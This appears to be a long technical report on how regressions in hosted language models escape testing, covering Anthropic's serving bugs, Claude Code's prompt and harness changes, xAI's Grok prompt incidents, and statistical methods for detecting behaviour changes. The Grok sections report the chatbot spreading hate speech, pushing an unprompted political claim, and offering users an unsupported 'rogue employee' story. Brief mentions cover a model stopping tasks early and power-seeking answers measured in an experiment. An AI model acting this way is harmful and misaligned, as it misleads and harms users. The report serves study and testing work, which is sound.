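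Canary releases can miss faults like these too. Anthropic did not report what its canary groups showed for the August changes, but a fault that depends on batch size may appear only when a server is busy, and a small group may not produce those conditions. A change elsewhere also made the routing fault much worse more than three weeks after it began. Testing Sonnet 4 again before release would have helped only if the test requests had gone through the same routing as customers' requests.

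The complaints were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so together they looked like random deterioration. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to a load-balancing change that seemed standard. Its privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users had other reasons to be annoyed that summer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, as saying that the service had capacity and reliability problems during much of July and August.

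Some outside engineers thought Anthropic had been testing at the wrong level. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was surprised that the company seemed to have no unit tests, which are small automatic checks on single pieces of code. He noted that the code Anthropic published to demonstrate the compiler bug only printed its results, and that the company's remedies were more evaluations of the whole model. His criticism is partly fair, because the most probable token must always be among the candidates, and a program can check that directly without asking Claude any questions. But a unit test that ran the operation that selects the candidates alone, with one batch size, could easily have passed, because the bug depended on the surrounding operations. The check would have had to run inside the real sampler, under many different loads.

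Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether using three kinds of hardware was worth the slower development and worse customer experience. Anthropic says it needs them for capacity and to serve customers in different places. Using different hardware also limited the damage, since the two TPU faults did not affect the third-party platforms.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic had already made some of these changes when it published the postmortem, and promised the others.

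| Fault or gap | Repair | Protection against a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to long-context servers | Corrected the routing, starting on 4 September | Promised to run quality evaluations continuously on production systems |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | Rolled back the misconfiguration on 2 September | Added tests for unexpected characters to the deployment process |
| The sampler lost the top token | Rolled back the new sampling code | Switched to exact top-k, moved more operations to 32-bit precision and worked with the compiler's engineers on a fix |
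| Evaluations could not separate working software from broken software | – | Developed more sensitive evaluations, and promised to keep improving them |
| Engineers could not connect complaints to changes | – | Promised better tools for investigating user reports while protecting privacy |

The switch to exact top-k is the most direct remedy because it removes the operation that failed. Anthropic had used the approximate version for speed, but discovered during the investigation that the exact one was no longer much slower. The switch may change which tokens near the top-p threshold are included, so Anthropic warned that a few customers might need to adjust their settings.

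The character test is narrower. It can catch a Thai word in an English answer, but it misses the syntax errors that the same fault produced in code, because those contain only ordinary characters. Continuous evaluation can catch more kinds of error, provided that the test requests take the same route as users' requests.

Anthropic did not describe its more sensitive evaluations. A company that has just repaired a fault can build such evaluations by running many test questions on both the broken and the repaired software and keeping the ones that give different results. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar method in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. Questions that both versions always get right, or always get wrong, lengthen the test without helping to detect a difference. The researchers, who work at Amazon, cut one large benchmark by almost half while keeping most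 of the questions on which the results changed.

### How to test whether two implementations are equivalent

The strictest test requires identical output, down to the last digit. Engineers can achieve this on a single type of chip by fixing the order of every addition, but doing so slows the software. Thinking Machines generated 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds with standard software and in 42 seconds with its improved deterministic version.

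Getting identical results from different chips is harder. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of additions in a model's linear layers, the large multiplications that make up most of its computation. Three generations of NVIDIA GPU then gave identical results in all seven test cases, while the best earlier method achieved this in none. Their method does not cover the rest of the model, and they did not test it on TPUs or Trainium, so a company with Anthropic's mix of hardware still has to decide how much difference between chips to accept.

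They also warn about careless comparisons. One model's standard prompt contained the current date, so when a set of tests ran past midnight, the two GPUs received different prompts. For that reason alone, answers to as many as 37.6% of the prompts diverged.

#### Comparing scores

If the outputs can't be identical, engineers can test whether one implementation scores worse than the other. Kübler and colleagues do this by giving both the same questions and looking only at those that just one answers correctly. Suppose the new implementation gets b questions wrong that the old one got right, and c questions right that the old one got wrong. If the two are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either one, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c fair coin tosses.

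Suppose two platforms answer the same 1,000 questions. The second gets 60 wrong that the first got right, and 40 right that the first got wrong, so its accuracy is 2 points lower. If the platforms were equally accurate, each of these 100 differences would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of 60 or more losses would be only 2.8%. This is reasonable evidence of a real loss. Treating the two scores as unrelated would miss it, because with both scores near 50%, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2.2 points.

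The Amazon team used this test on a small Llama model after storing some of its intermediate results less precisely. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points across several benchmarks, and a result that extreme would occur by chance less than 2 times in 100,000. The test did not flag changes that were harmless in theory. The team published its code, so others can check the method.

Showing that two implementations are equivalent takes more than failing to find a loss. A company must first state the largest difference it would accept, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares two compressed versions of the same Qwen model. Their scores on 1,000 school mathematics questions were only 0.58 points apart, but the two versions disagreed on almost 18% of the questions. Because they disagreed so often, 2,730 questions would be needed to establish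 that the true difference was within 2 points either way. Anthropic says it has "strict equivalence standards" but has not published the margin it uses.

#### Comparing tokens

Test scores discard most of the evidence in a long answer by counting it only as right or wrong. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks every token instead. The software being tested generates an answer using a known seed, the number that determines its random choices. A trusted copy of the model then reads the finished answer, which is several times faster than writing it, and calculates which token it would have chosen at each position with the same seed. The further the actual token falls behind the trusted copy's choice, the higher that token's score. Correct implementations usually agree on more than 98% of tokens, so the researchers average the scores over hundreds or thousands of tokens and check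 whether the result is unusual.

Karvonen's team, which includes an Anthropic employee, cites the August faults as a reason for such checks, though it mistakenly attributes the Thai characters to the fault that dropped the most likely token. The team did not test its method on Anthropic's bugs. The method should easily catch a stray Thai word, because it gives the maximum score to any token that the trusted copy's top-p or top-k step would have excluded.

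The team did simulate a subtler fault, in which the sampler ignored the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top 2 or the top 32. The method detected both versions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In a larger Qwen model, it could not reliably detect the top-2 version when the researchers treated results from two types of GPU as equally acceptable, because the ordinary differences between the GPUs were too large. It could when the tested and trusted set-ups used the same hardware, or when the researchers gave more weight to rare, large differences. Anthropic would have the same difficulty with differing hardware when comparing a TPU with a GPU, though it could also compare each kind of chip with a trusted set-up of the same kind.

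#### Comparing programs

Another approach is to compare the calculations themselves. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a tool that represents two implementations of a model as graphs of mathematical operations and tries to establish, piece by piece, that the graphs compute the same function. This avoids relying on output tests, which become unreliable as small rounding differences build up. The tool might still miss a fault like Anthropic's third one, where the program's operations were right but the compiler translated them wrongly.

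#### Comparing companies that host the same model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model, and anyone can compare their services. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from companies hosting four Llama models with answers produced using Meta's published weights. In 11 of 31 cases, the answers differed by more than chance would explain. Each check cost less than a dollar. Such a difference may come from deliberate compression or a bug, and it does not necessarily mean the answers are worse.

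Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes a set of tests for companies that host them. The first checks temperature and top-p, because many complaints about poor scores turned out to involve the wrong sampling settings, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The rest look for particular faults. For example, a five-minute test checks that image input works at all, and a mathematics test with very long answers exposes memory and compression faults that short tests miss. Moonshot needed about 15 hours to run everything on two servers with eight GPUs each.

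vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes using an earlier version of the tool to test whether Kimi K2 could call tools such as web search. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid calls in 4,000 requests, but the same weights running on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, made only 218. The main cause was that vLLM left out the marker that starts the model's reply. vLLM also garbled some empty messages in the conversation history and rejected tool calls whose labels were slightly irregular. After Moonshot corrected the prompt template, valid calls rose to about 1,000.

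A host can also pass a short test but do badly on longer work. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), an audit of hosted models, measured how far each service's output drifted from what it should have been. Drift had little connection with accuracy on difficult science questions. But extreme drift coincided with lower pass rates on Terminal-Bench, where a model carries out long tasks on a computer and a single bad token has many more chances to cause a failure.

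## How do changes to prompts, settings and surrounding software get past testing?

Between 4 March and 20 April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code worse three times without changing the model's weights or the software that runs it. Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, reads a user's files, edits them and runs commands. Anthropic lowered one of its default settings, introduced a bug into its harness and added a line to its system prompt. Anthropic's postmortem gives these dates:

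| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug deleted earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes also affected two related products, but not customers who sent requests directly to the models through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

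The lower effort setting and the deletion bug overlapped for 12 days, and none of the three problems was present from 10 to 16 April. People who complained in early March, early April and mid-April could therefore have been describing different faults. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback or reproduce the problems. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, the company's early public statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

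### A setting that the tests had measured

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers or acts. More reasoning generally gives better results, but at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Before Anthropic lowered the setting, its tests had shown that quality would drop, so the mistake was in judging what customers wanted. An evaluation can measure how much accuracy is lost and how much time is saved, but not how long users would wait to avoid a bad edit.

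Anthropic added startup notices and a selector in the program to make the effort setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, it made high effort the default again, and later set a higher default for Opus 4.7.

### How the bug deleted Claude's reasoning

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so Claude Code resends the conversation with every new message. The conversation normally includes Claude's earlier reasoning, which records why it made each edit. To save time and money, Anthropic's servers temporarily cache the text they have already processed.

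Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team described the problem with this arrangement on Hacker News. Normally the servers have to process only the newest message, but after an hour without activity the cache is gone and they must process the whole conversation again. A user who returned to a conversation of 900,000 tokens could use a large part of their usage allowance on one message. The team tried advising users on social media and adding a tip to the product. It then tried removing old tool results, messages or reasoning from idle conversations, and found that removing reasoning worked best.

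Claude Code was supposed to delete older reasoning once, when the user returned, and then go back to sending all new reasoning. The bug made it repeat the deletion with every message for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning.

In this invented session, a developer is working on a payroll program. Claude produces one block of reasoning for each message, so R1 is its reasoning about message 1.

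| Message | What the developer asks for | Reasoning sent as intended | Reasoning sent with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An explanation of the program | – | – |
| 2 | A list of likely errors | R1 | R1 |
| | *The developer goes to lunch for 70 minutes* | | |
| 3 | Correct dates on the payslips | R2 | R2 |
| 4 | A test for the new dates | R2, R3 | R3 |
| 5 | The same date format in the annual summary | R2, R3, R4 | R4 |

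While working on message 3, Claude notices that the invoices also use the program's shared date function, so it leaves that function alone and writes a separate one for payslips. Its reason for doing this is in R3. At message 5, Claude can still read the code it wrote, but R3 is gone. It may now decide that changing the shared function is simplest, which would break the invoices.

Users described this kind of behaviour as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The effect was worse for anyone who sent a message while Claude was using a tool, because Claude then lost its reasoning about the current task too. Each deletion also changed the earlier part of the conversation, so the servers could no longer reuse their cached copy. This probably made many idle sessions more expensive, although the change was meant to make them cheaper. Anthropic believes the loss of caching is also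 why some users ran through their allowances unusually fast.

Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison had 11 open when he read the postmortem. He had closed dozens more a few days earlier, and estimated that he prompted more in old sessions than in new ones. The postmortem does not give the share of sessions that had been idle for an hour.

Some users objected even to the intended design, which would also have removed R1 without asking. One suggested on Hacker News that Claude Code should show the cost of resuming a conversation and let the user decide. Another commenter, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), suspected that Anthropic mainly wanted to cut its costs. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it says it never degrades its models on purpose. Outsiders can't determine the motive,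 but the repeated deletion was a bug, and it used up some of the computing power the change was supposed to save.

### Why the checks passed the bug

Anthropic does not say what each of its software checks covered, but the way the bug worked suggests why they all missed it.

Claude Code mistakenly kept sending the server a request to clear old reasoning. One unit test could confirm that Claude Code sent the request, and another could confirm that the server cleared the reasoning. Both would pass, because each component did what its own code required.

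End-to-end tests run the whole program on a sample task. If a test finishes within an hour and does not simulate a break, the session never becomes idle and the bug never starts. Even a test with a simulated break could miss the bug, because the correct and faulty versions in the table send the same reasoning at message 3 and differ only from message 4. To catch it, an engineer would have had to continue the conversation after the break and compare what Claude Code sent each time.

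The bug was also hard to catch in code review because it arose from the interaction of three systems: Claude Code's handling of the conversation, the API and the model's extended reasoning. A reviewer who saw the code for only one of them could easily approve the change. During the investigation, Anthropic reran its automated reviewer on the faulty change and included the other code needed for context. The reviewer found the bug when using Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but it is only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, and the company did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

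Staff might have noticed in their own work that Claude was becoming forgetful, but many used a version built for testing new features. Two unrelated changes also hid the bug. One was an experiment with message queues that ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic does not explain how either change hid the bug. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and it credits users who sent reports or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

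### How a length limit passed weeks of testing

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, which according to Anthropic makes it better at hard problems but also uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, engineers added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. They tested the change for several weeks, found no regression in the evaluations they ran, and released it on the same day as Opus 4.7. Users who noticed a difference that day could not easily tell whether the model or the prompt had caused it.

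Anthropic found the problem through ablation, removing individual lines from the system prompt and comparing the results on a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit in its next release. Running the original tests for more weeks would probably not have revealed the drop, because it appeared on tasks those tests didn't cover.

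The postmortem does not name the evaluation or give the number of tasks in it. It also does not specify whether the 3% drop is in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. A score of 60% would fall to 57% in the first case and 58.2% in the second. Engineers who test many lines on many evaluations will also see some drops by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models' scores dropped, but Anthropic published no margin of error. Removing the line was still sensible, since its only known benefit was shorter answers.

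Removing prompt lines one at a time, known as ablation, can miss the effect of lines that overlap. If two lines both instruct the model to be brief, removing either one leaves the other in force, so the score may hardly change and both lines look harmless. Engineers have to remove both together to find the effect, and a 40-line prompt contains 780 pairs. Testing a new line alone can also miss problems, because some lines cause harm only alongside others. Anthropic wrote that the length limit hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", so the team needed to test it inside the complete prompt.

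Complaints continued after Anthropic removed the length limit. InfoQ describes a Reddit user who said that the prompt still contained instructions to be concise after 20 April. The user built a tool to counteract them and said that it improved the results. This is a single report without a controlled comparison, and Anthropic had only said that it removed the length limit, not every instruction about brevity.

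### An edit that avoided review at xAI

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly on the social network X when users tag it, so a bad instruction can cause a failure that thousands of people see at once.

In February 2025, users reading Grok's prompt found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The change was already live, and xAI removed it after they pointed it out. Fortune (2025) quotes Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, as blaming an employee who had come from OpenAI. He added that the system was working as it should and that he was glad xAI kept its prompts open for users to read. In a post he later deleted, which Willison reproduces in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation.

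A more serious incident followed on 14 May, when Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated topics, such as business software. The next day, xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one had bypassed it.

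xAI did not say who that was, what the new instruction said or how the person avoided review. Grok told users that a "rogue employee" had done it, but a chatbot's account of its developer's internal affairs is not evidence. The person who wrote the instruction may have got exactly the behaviour they wanted. It counts as a deployment regression only because the company, by its own account, had not approved it.

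xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch for bad answers 24 hours a day, in case automated systems missed them.

### Old instructions that returned by accident

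Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, engineers changed code that prepares requests before they reach the model. The change unexpectedly added old instructions, which the company no longer used, to the bot's prompt. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

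xAI's statement also described its usual tests. The company first evaluates a new model by itself, then connects it to the bot and tests the two together, using a range of the personalities found on X. It did not say whether it had run these tests on the July update or, if so, why they had missed the problem.

To find out which instructions were responsible, xAI ran several ablations and other experiments. Anthropic had used ablation to look for an effect it had not yet seen, whereas xAI already had plenty of bad replies and needed to trace them to their source. It identified three instructions:

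- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply as a human would, keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post already said.

According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to prioritise engaging the user over its other values and to reinforce views already present in a thread, including hate speech. Only the first instruction looks risky by itself. Matching a user's tone is ordinary advice for a chatbot and works well for a question about football, but with an antisemitic post it amounts to an instruction to sound antisemitic. A reviewer who read the instructions without trying them on hostile posts could easily have approved them.

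xAI published no counts from its experiments, so it is unclear how much each line contributed or whether one would have been enough. Its explanation works best for replies to posts that were already extreme. Engadget reported that in some cases Grok made Nazi references without any such prompting, which fits less well, although xAI's claim about engaging replies might cover it. Musk had also announced a significantly improved Grok a few days earlier. xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying model, but nobody outside the company could run the old instructions on different versions to check.

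After deleting the instructions, xAI simulated the threads that had produced the bad replies and confirmed that the problem was gone. It said it had also added "observability systems and pre-release processes", but did not describe them.

The incident then caused a further problem. In a statement that Willison quoted on 15 July, xAI said that Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the internet when asked for one. Some searches found the meme about "MechaHitler", and Grok gave that as its name. xAI adjusted the prompt and published the change on GitHub. A fixed test set would be unlikely to catch a fault like this, because the answer depended on what other people had recently posted.

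### Which remedy fits which fault?

The two companies' remedies address different weaknesses. The table covers the deletion bug, the length limit and the Grok incidents, but not the lower effort setting, whose effect Anthropic had measured in advance.

| Remedy | Promised by | What it could have caught or limited | What it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad evaluations on each model for every prompt change | Anthropic | The length limit | The deletion bug, which came from a code change |
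| Limiting model-specific instructions to the intended model | Anthropic | The length limit's effect on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Its effect on Opus 4.7 |
| More staff using the public build | Anthropic | The deletion bug, in some sessions | A small loss of quality from the length limit |
| Code review with access to more of the related code | Anthropic | The deletion bug | The length limit, which contained no coding error |
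| Review that employees cannot bypass | xAI | The May edit | The July update, if reviewers saw only the new code |
| Published prompts | xAI | The February and May edits, after release | The July instructions |
| Monitoring at all hours | xAI | Both the May and July incidents, after release | Small or private losses of quality |

Anthropic also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable.

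Having staff use the public build is a limited remedy. Employees would run the same software as customers, but the display change had hidden the deletion bug in most command-line sessions of the public version too. To notice the bug, staff would also have needed to return to old conversations as often as Willison does.

Evaluating every prompt change is more promising, provided that the evaluations cover what users care about. In July 2026, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team discussed their methods with Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt change improved the product, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence". The team starts with coding ability, where it can check whether Claude fixed the bug and passed the tests. It is now adding tests for behaviour that annoys users,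 such as telling them to go to sleep, or stopping after two of five steps to ask whether to continue. The team chooses these tests from user complaints, so many will catch only the return of a known problem.

Wu also said that some instructions in the prompt had been right about 90% of the time, but the model received them every time. This applies to the length limit, which allowed longer final answers when a task needed more detail but made no exception for text between tool calls. By the time of the interview, each model had its own system prompt, and the team had cut the prompt for its newest models by 80%. A shorter prompt has fewer lines that can conflict and takes less work to ablate.

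How well review works depends on who can approve a change and whether anyone can make one without approval. Shihipar told Willison that Claude Code's system prompt has a designated owner, who must approve every edit. A rule like this could have stopped the May edit to Grok if the software had enforced it. It would have been less useful against the length limit, which a careful owner could have approved after weeks of good results. Wu said Anthropic is also letting its automated reviewer handle changes to the outer parts of its products without a human. After an incident, the team adds the change that caused it to a test set for the reviewer. This should help with similar bugs, but it doesn't show much about how the reviewer will handle new kinds.

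Publishing a prompt lets outsiders read it, but only if the published copy matches the one in use. Willison could not find the line about offending the politically correct in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company was updating the collection by hand, and he suggested publishing each new prompt automatically. Automatic publishing might still have missed the July fault if the software copied the approved prompt before the upstream code added the old instructions.

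Other developers published less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in July 2025 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not publish system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps, but without the tool descriptions. A year later, Willison told the Claude Code team that he still had to intercept the program's traffic to read its prompt. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, according to a later edition by the institute. Occasional reports would do little to help trace a change like the length limit, which lasted four days.

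Monitoring limits the damage from a fault that has already reached users. It suits Grok's public replies, where the worst failures are obvious to anyone reading them. Yet xAI staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, and the bot kept running until that afternoon. A monitoring team needs the authority to switch the system off as well as people on duty to watch it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists real-time monitoring and alerts based on public comments on X. It deals mainly with catastrophic risks and sets no rule for reviewing prompt changes. But it also says that xAI uses system prompts to make its models refuse dangerous requests and to tell them not to deceive users, so a careless edit could weaken a safeguard as well as change Grok's tone.

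The deletion bug and the July update both unintentionally changed the text that reached the model. Engineers could look for such faults by recording the complete request just before the model receives it and comparing it with what they meant to send. For the payroll session, this test would fail at message 4, where R2 is missing. For Grok, it would fail on any instruction not in the approved prompt. The test would not involve judging the model's answers, so it would avoid the random variation that makes small changes in behaviour hard to detect.

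## How small a behaviour change can a test detect?

Many regressions show up only in a model's answers, which also vary by chance, so the number of prompts in a test limits how small a change it can detect. A test with 1,000 prompts per version will usually miss a fall in the pass rate from 70% to 67%, while one with 3,800 will usually detect it. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, says the methods for calculating these limits are decades old. But researchers have mostly reported scores without a margin of error. The worked examples below use invented numbers unless they name a source.

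### False alarms and missed changes

A company can test only a small sample of the prompts its users might send. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. If a version would pass a share p of the whole pool, its score on n independent prompts will typically miss p by about one standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

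If a version would pass 70% of the pool, the standard error on 1,000 prompts is about 1.4 points, so about 95% of such tests would give a score between 67.2% and 72.8%. This sampling error occurs even if nothing is wrong with the test.

Because of sampling error, a test can show a change when there is none, which is a false alarm, or fail to detect a real one. The significance level, usually 5%, is the rate of false alarms the developer will accept when nothing has changed. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means missing one such change in five.

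A developer can check a test's false-alarm rate by comparing a model with itself. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked each of 40 configurations of two small open models the same questions twice. On one set of questions, 2 of the 40 comparisons showed a significant difference, matching the 5% expected by chance.

### How many prompts a test needs

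Suppose a company tests the old and new versions on separate sets of prompts. The number it needs for each version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true pass rates of the old and new versions, and d is the difference between them. The value z₁ sets the false-alarm rate and is 1.96 for a 5% test for changes in either direction. The value z₂ sets the power and is 0.84 for 80% power.

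For a fall from 70% to 67%, this gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,800

With only 1,000 prompts per version, the test has about 30% power, so it would miss a 3-point fall about 70% of the time. The formula divides by the square of the change, so halving the change roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed, and detecting a 1.5-point fall takes about 15,000. A company more concerned about missing a harmful change could aim for 90% power, which raises the number for a 3-point fall to about 5,000.

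A report of "no regression" therefore means little unless it states the smallest change the test could have detected. Outsiders can't work this out for the tests that Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code passed, because the company did not publish how many tasks they included.

The prompts also have to be independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error was three times as large, which makes the test about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. Rewordings of the same prompt are not independent either. Kaplan asked each question in six different wordings and found that the similarity of the answers increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold.

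### When a fault affects only some requests

A severe fault may barely change the average pass rate if it affects few requests. This hypothetical calculation uses the smallest and largest shares of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic reported were affected by its routing fault. It assumes that the pass rate is normally 70% and falls by 20 percentage points on affected requests, but Anthropic published neither figure.

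| Comparison | Fall in the pass rate | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before and after, with 0.8% affected | 0.16 points | About 1.3 million |
| All traffic before and after, with 16% affected | 3.2 points | About 3,300 |
| Faulty servers against healthy servers | 20 points | About 90 |

The fault is equally bad for an affected user in all three rows. In the first row, averaging over all traffic makes the measured effect 125 times smaller, and the number of requests needed to detect it grows with the square of that dilution. Comparing the two groups of servers directly avoids the dilution. Even if only 0.8% of traffic reaches the faulty servers, about 11,000 requests would include 90 that those servers handled. But the company has to record which server handled each request, and somebody has to think to compare the results by server.

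Averaging over different kinds of behaviour can also hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan trained a Qwen model on harmful medical advice and tested it on seven aspects of behaviour. The share of acceptable answers fell by 2.6 percentage points overall, which was within the noise. But it fell by about 18 points on questions about whether the model would seek resources or influence it didn't need.

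### Comparing versions prompt by prompt

Developers can detect smaller changes by giving both versions the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt. Some prompts are harder than others, so if each version gets a separate set, one set may be easier. This table shows how two versions might do on the same 1,000 prompts.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 640 | 60 |
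| Old version fails | 60 | 240 |

Each version passes 700 prompts, but they fail different ones. McNemar's test is a version of the coin-toss test described earlier that looks for changes in either direction. With b prompts that only the old version passes and c that only the new version passes, its statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the versions are equally good overall, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Here it is zero. Now suppose b is 65 and c is 35, so the new version scores 67%. The statistic is then 30²/100 = 9. A value at least that large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time.

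When both versions answer the same prompts, the number of prompts needed is approximately (z₁ + z₂)² f/d², where f is the share of prompts on which their results differ. If f is 10%, detecting a 3-point fall takes about 870 prompts, compared with about 3,800 per version when each answers a separate set. Miller gets 969 under similar assumptions and suggests that new test sets should have at least 1,000 questions.

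A McNemar statistic of zero means that gains and losses balance, but behaviour may still have changed. Kübler and colleagues found that between 1.3% and 2.8% of results changed when they reran a Llama model or moved it to different hardware or software. In a compressed version, 8.7% changed with no loss of accuracy. They argue that changed results alone are therefore not evidence of degradation, which is right for average accuracy. But equal scores would hide a serious problem if the 60 lost prompts in the table were all about medicine and the 60 gains were all film trivia. Developers need to look at which prompts changed, and run them several times to find out which changes persist.

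Running every prompt several times also makes the comparison more sensitive. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise caused by varying answers to the same question from noise caused by the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the first kind, but that was the larger kind in paired comparisons on most of the tests Wang studied.

Wang uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, as an example. If two models each solve about half the problems and answer each problem once, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different in an unpaired comparison. Pairing the results by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. A true difference must be about 1.4 times the threshold for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

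Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation. Doing so changes the model's behaviour, so the company would be testing something different from what its users get.

### Behaviour that almost never happens

Some behaviour is so rare that a test may find no cases at all. Suppose a company checks n independent responses and finds none. If the true rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with it is the one that makes this probability 5%:

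(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If none of n sampled responses shows a behaviour, the 95% upper bound p on its rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 100,000 responses contain no cases, the upper bound is about 0.003%, or 1 response in 33,000. A chatbot that writes 100 million responses a day could still produce about 3,000 cases a day.

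The bound applies only to the kind of traffic in the sample. A sample of 100,000 English conversations doesn't put a bound on how often the behaviour occurs in Thai, and the rate can vary even within one release.

Detecting an increase in a rare behaviour takes more data than setting an upper bound on its rate. A company would need about 785,000 responses from each version to distinguish a rate of 0.003% from one of 0.006%. Kaplan calculates that even distinguishing 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent responses per version. Kaplan also notes that published rates of broad misbehaviour in open models are often below 1%, and that one well-known test used only eight questions. Repeating those questions thousands of times would give precise rates for them, but not for similar questions.

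### Watching many measurements

Each extra measurement adds another chance of a false alarm. If a company compares two identical versions on 20 independent measurements at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A team that checks all 20 every day for a month runs 600 tests and should expect about 30 false alarms. After a few weeks, staff may start to ignore alarms caused by real changes.

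The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 measurements, each has to reach the 0.25% level, and detecting a fall from 70% to 67% takes about 7,200 prompts per version, up from 3,800. Splitting results by server also adds tests, but detecting a large fault takes few extra requests per group. A company that compared 100 groups of servers with a healthy group would need about 215 requests from each to find the 20-point fall, up from 90.

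The correction makes it harder to detect a small drop in scores across several benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues combine benchmark results in three ways. The first pools all the questions, which works best when a fault affects every benchmark. The second uses the most significant drop, which works better when a fault affects only one. The third, Fisher's method, combines the p-values from each benchmark and is a compromise between the other two. The researchers raise an alarm if any of the three results is significant at 5%. In theory, this could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time, but the rate was usually lower in their simulations.

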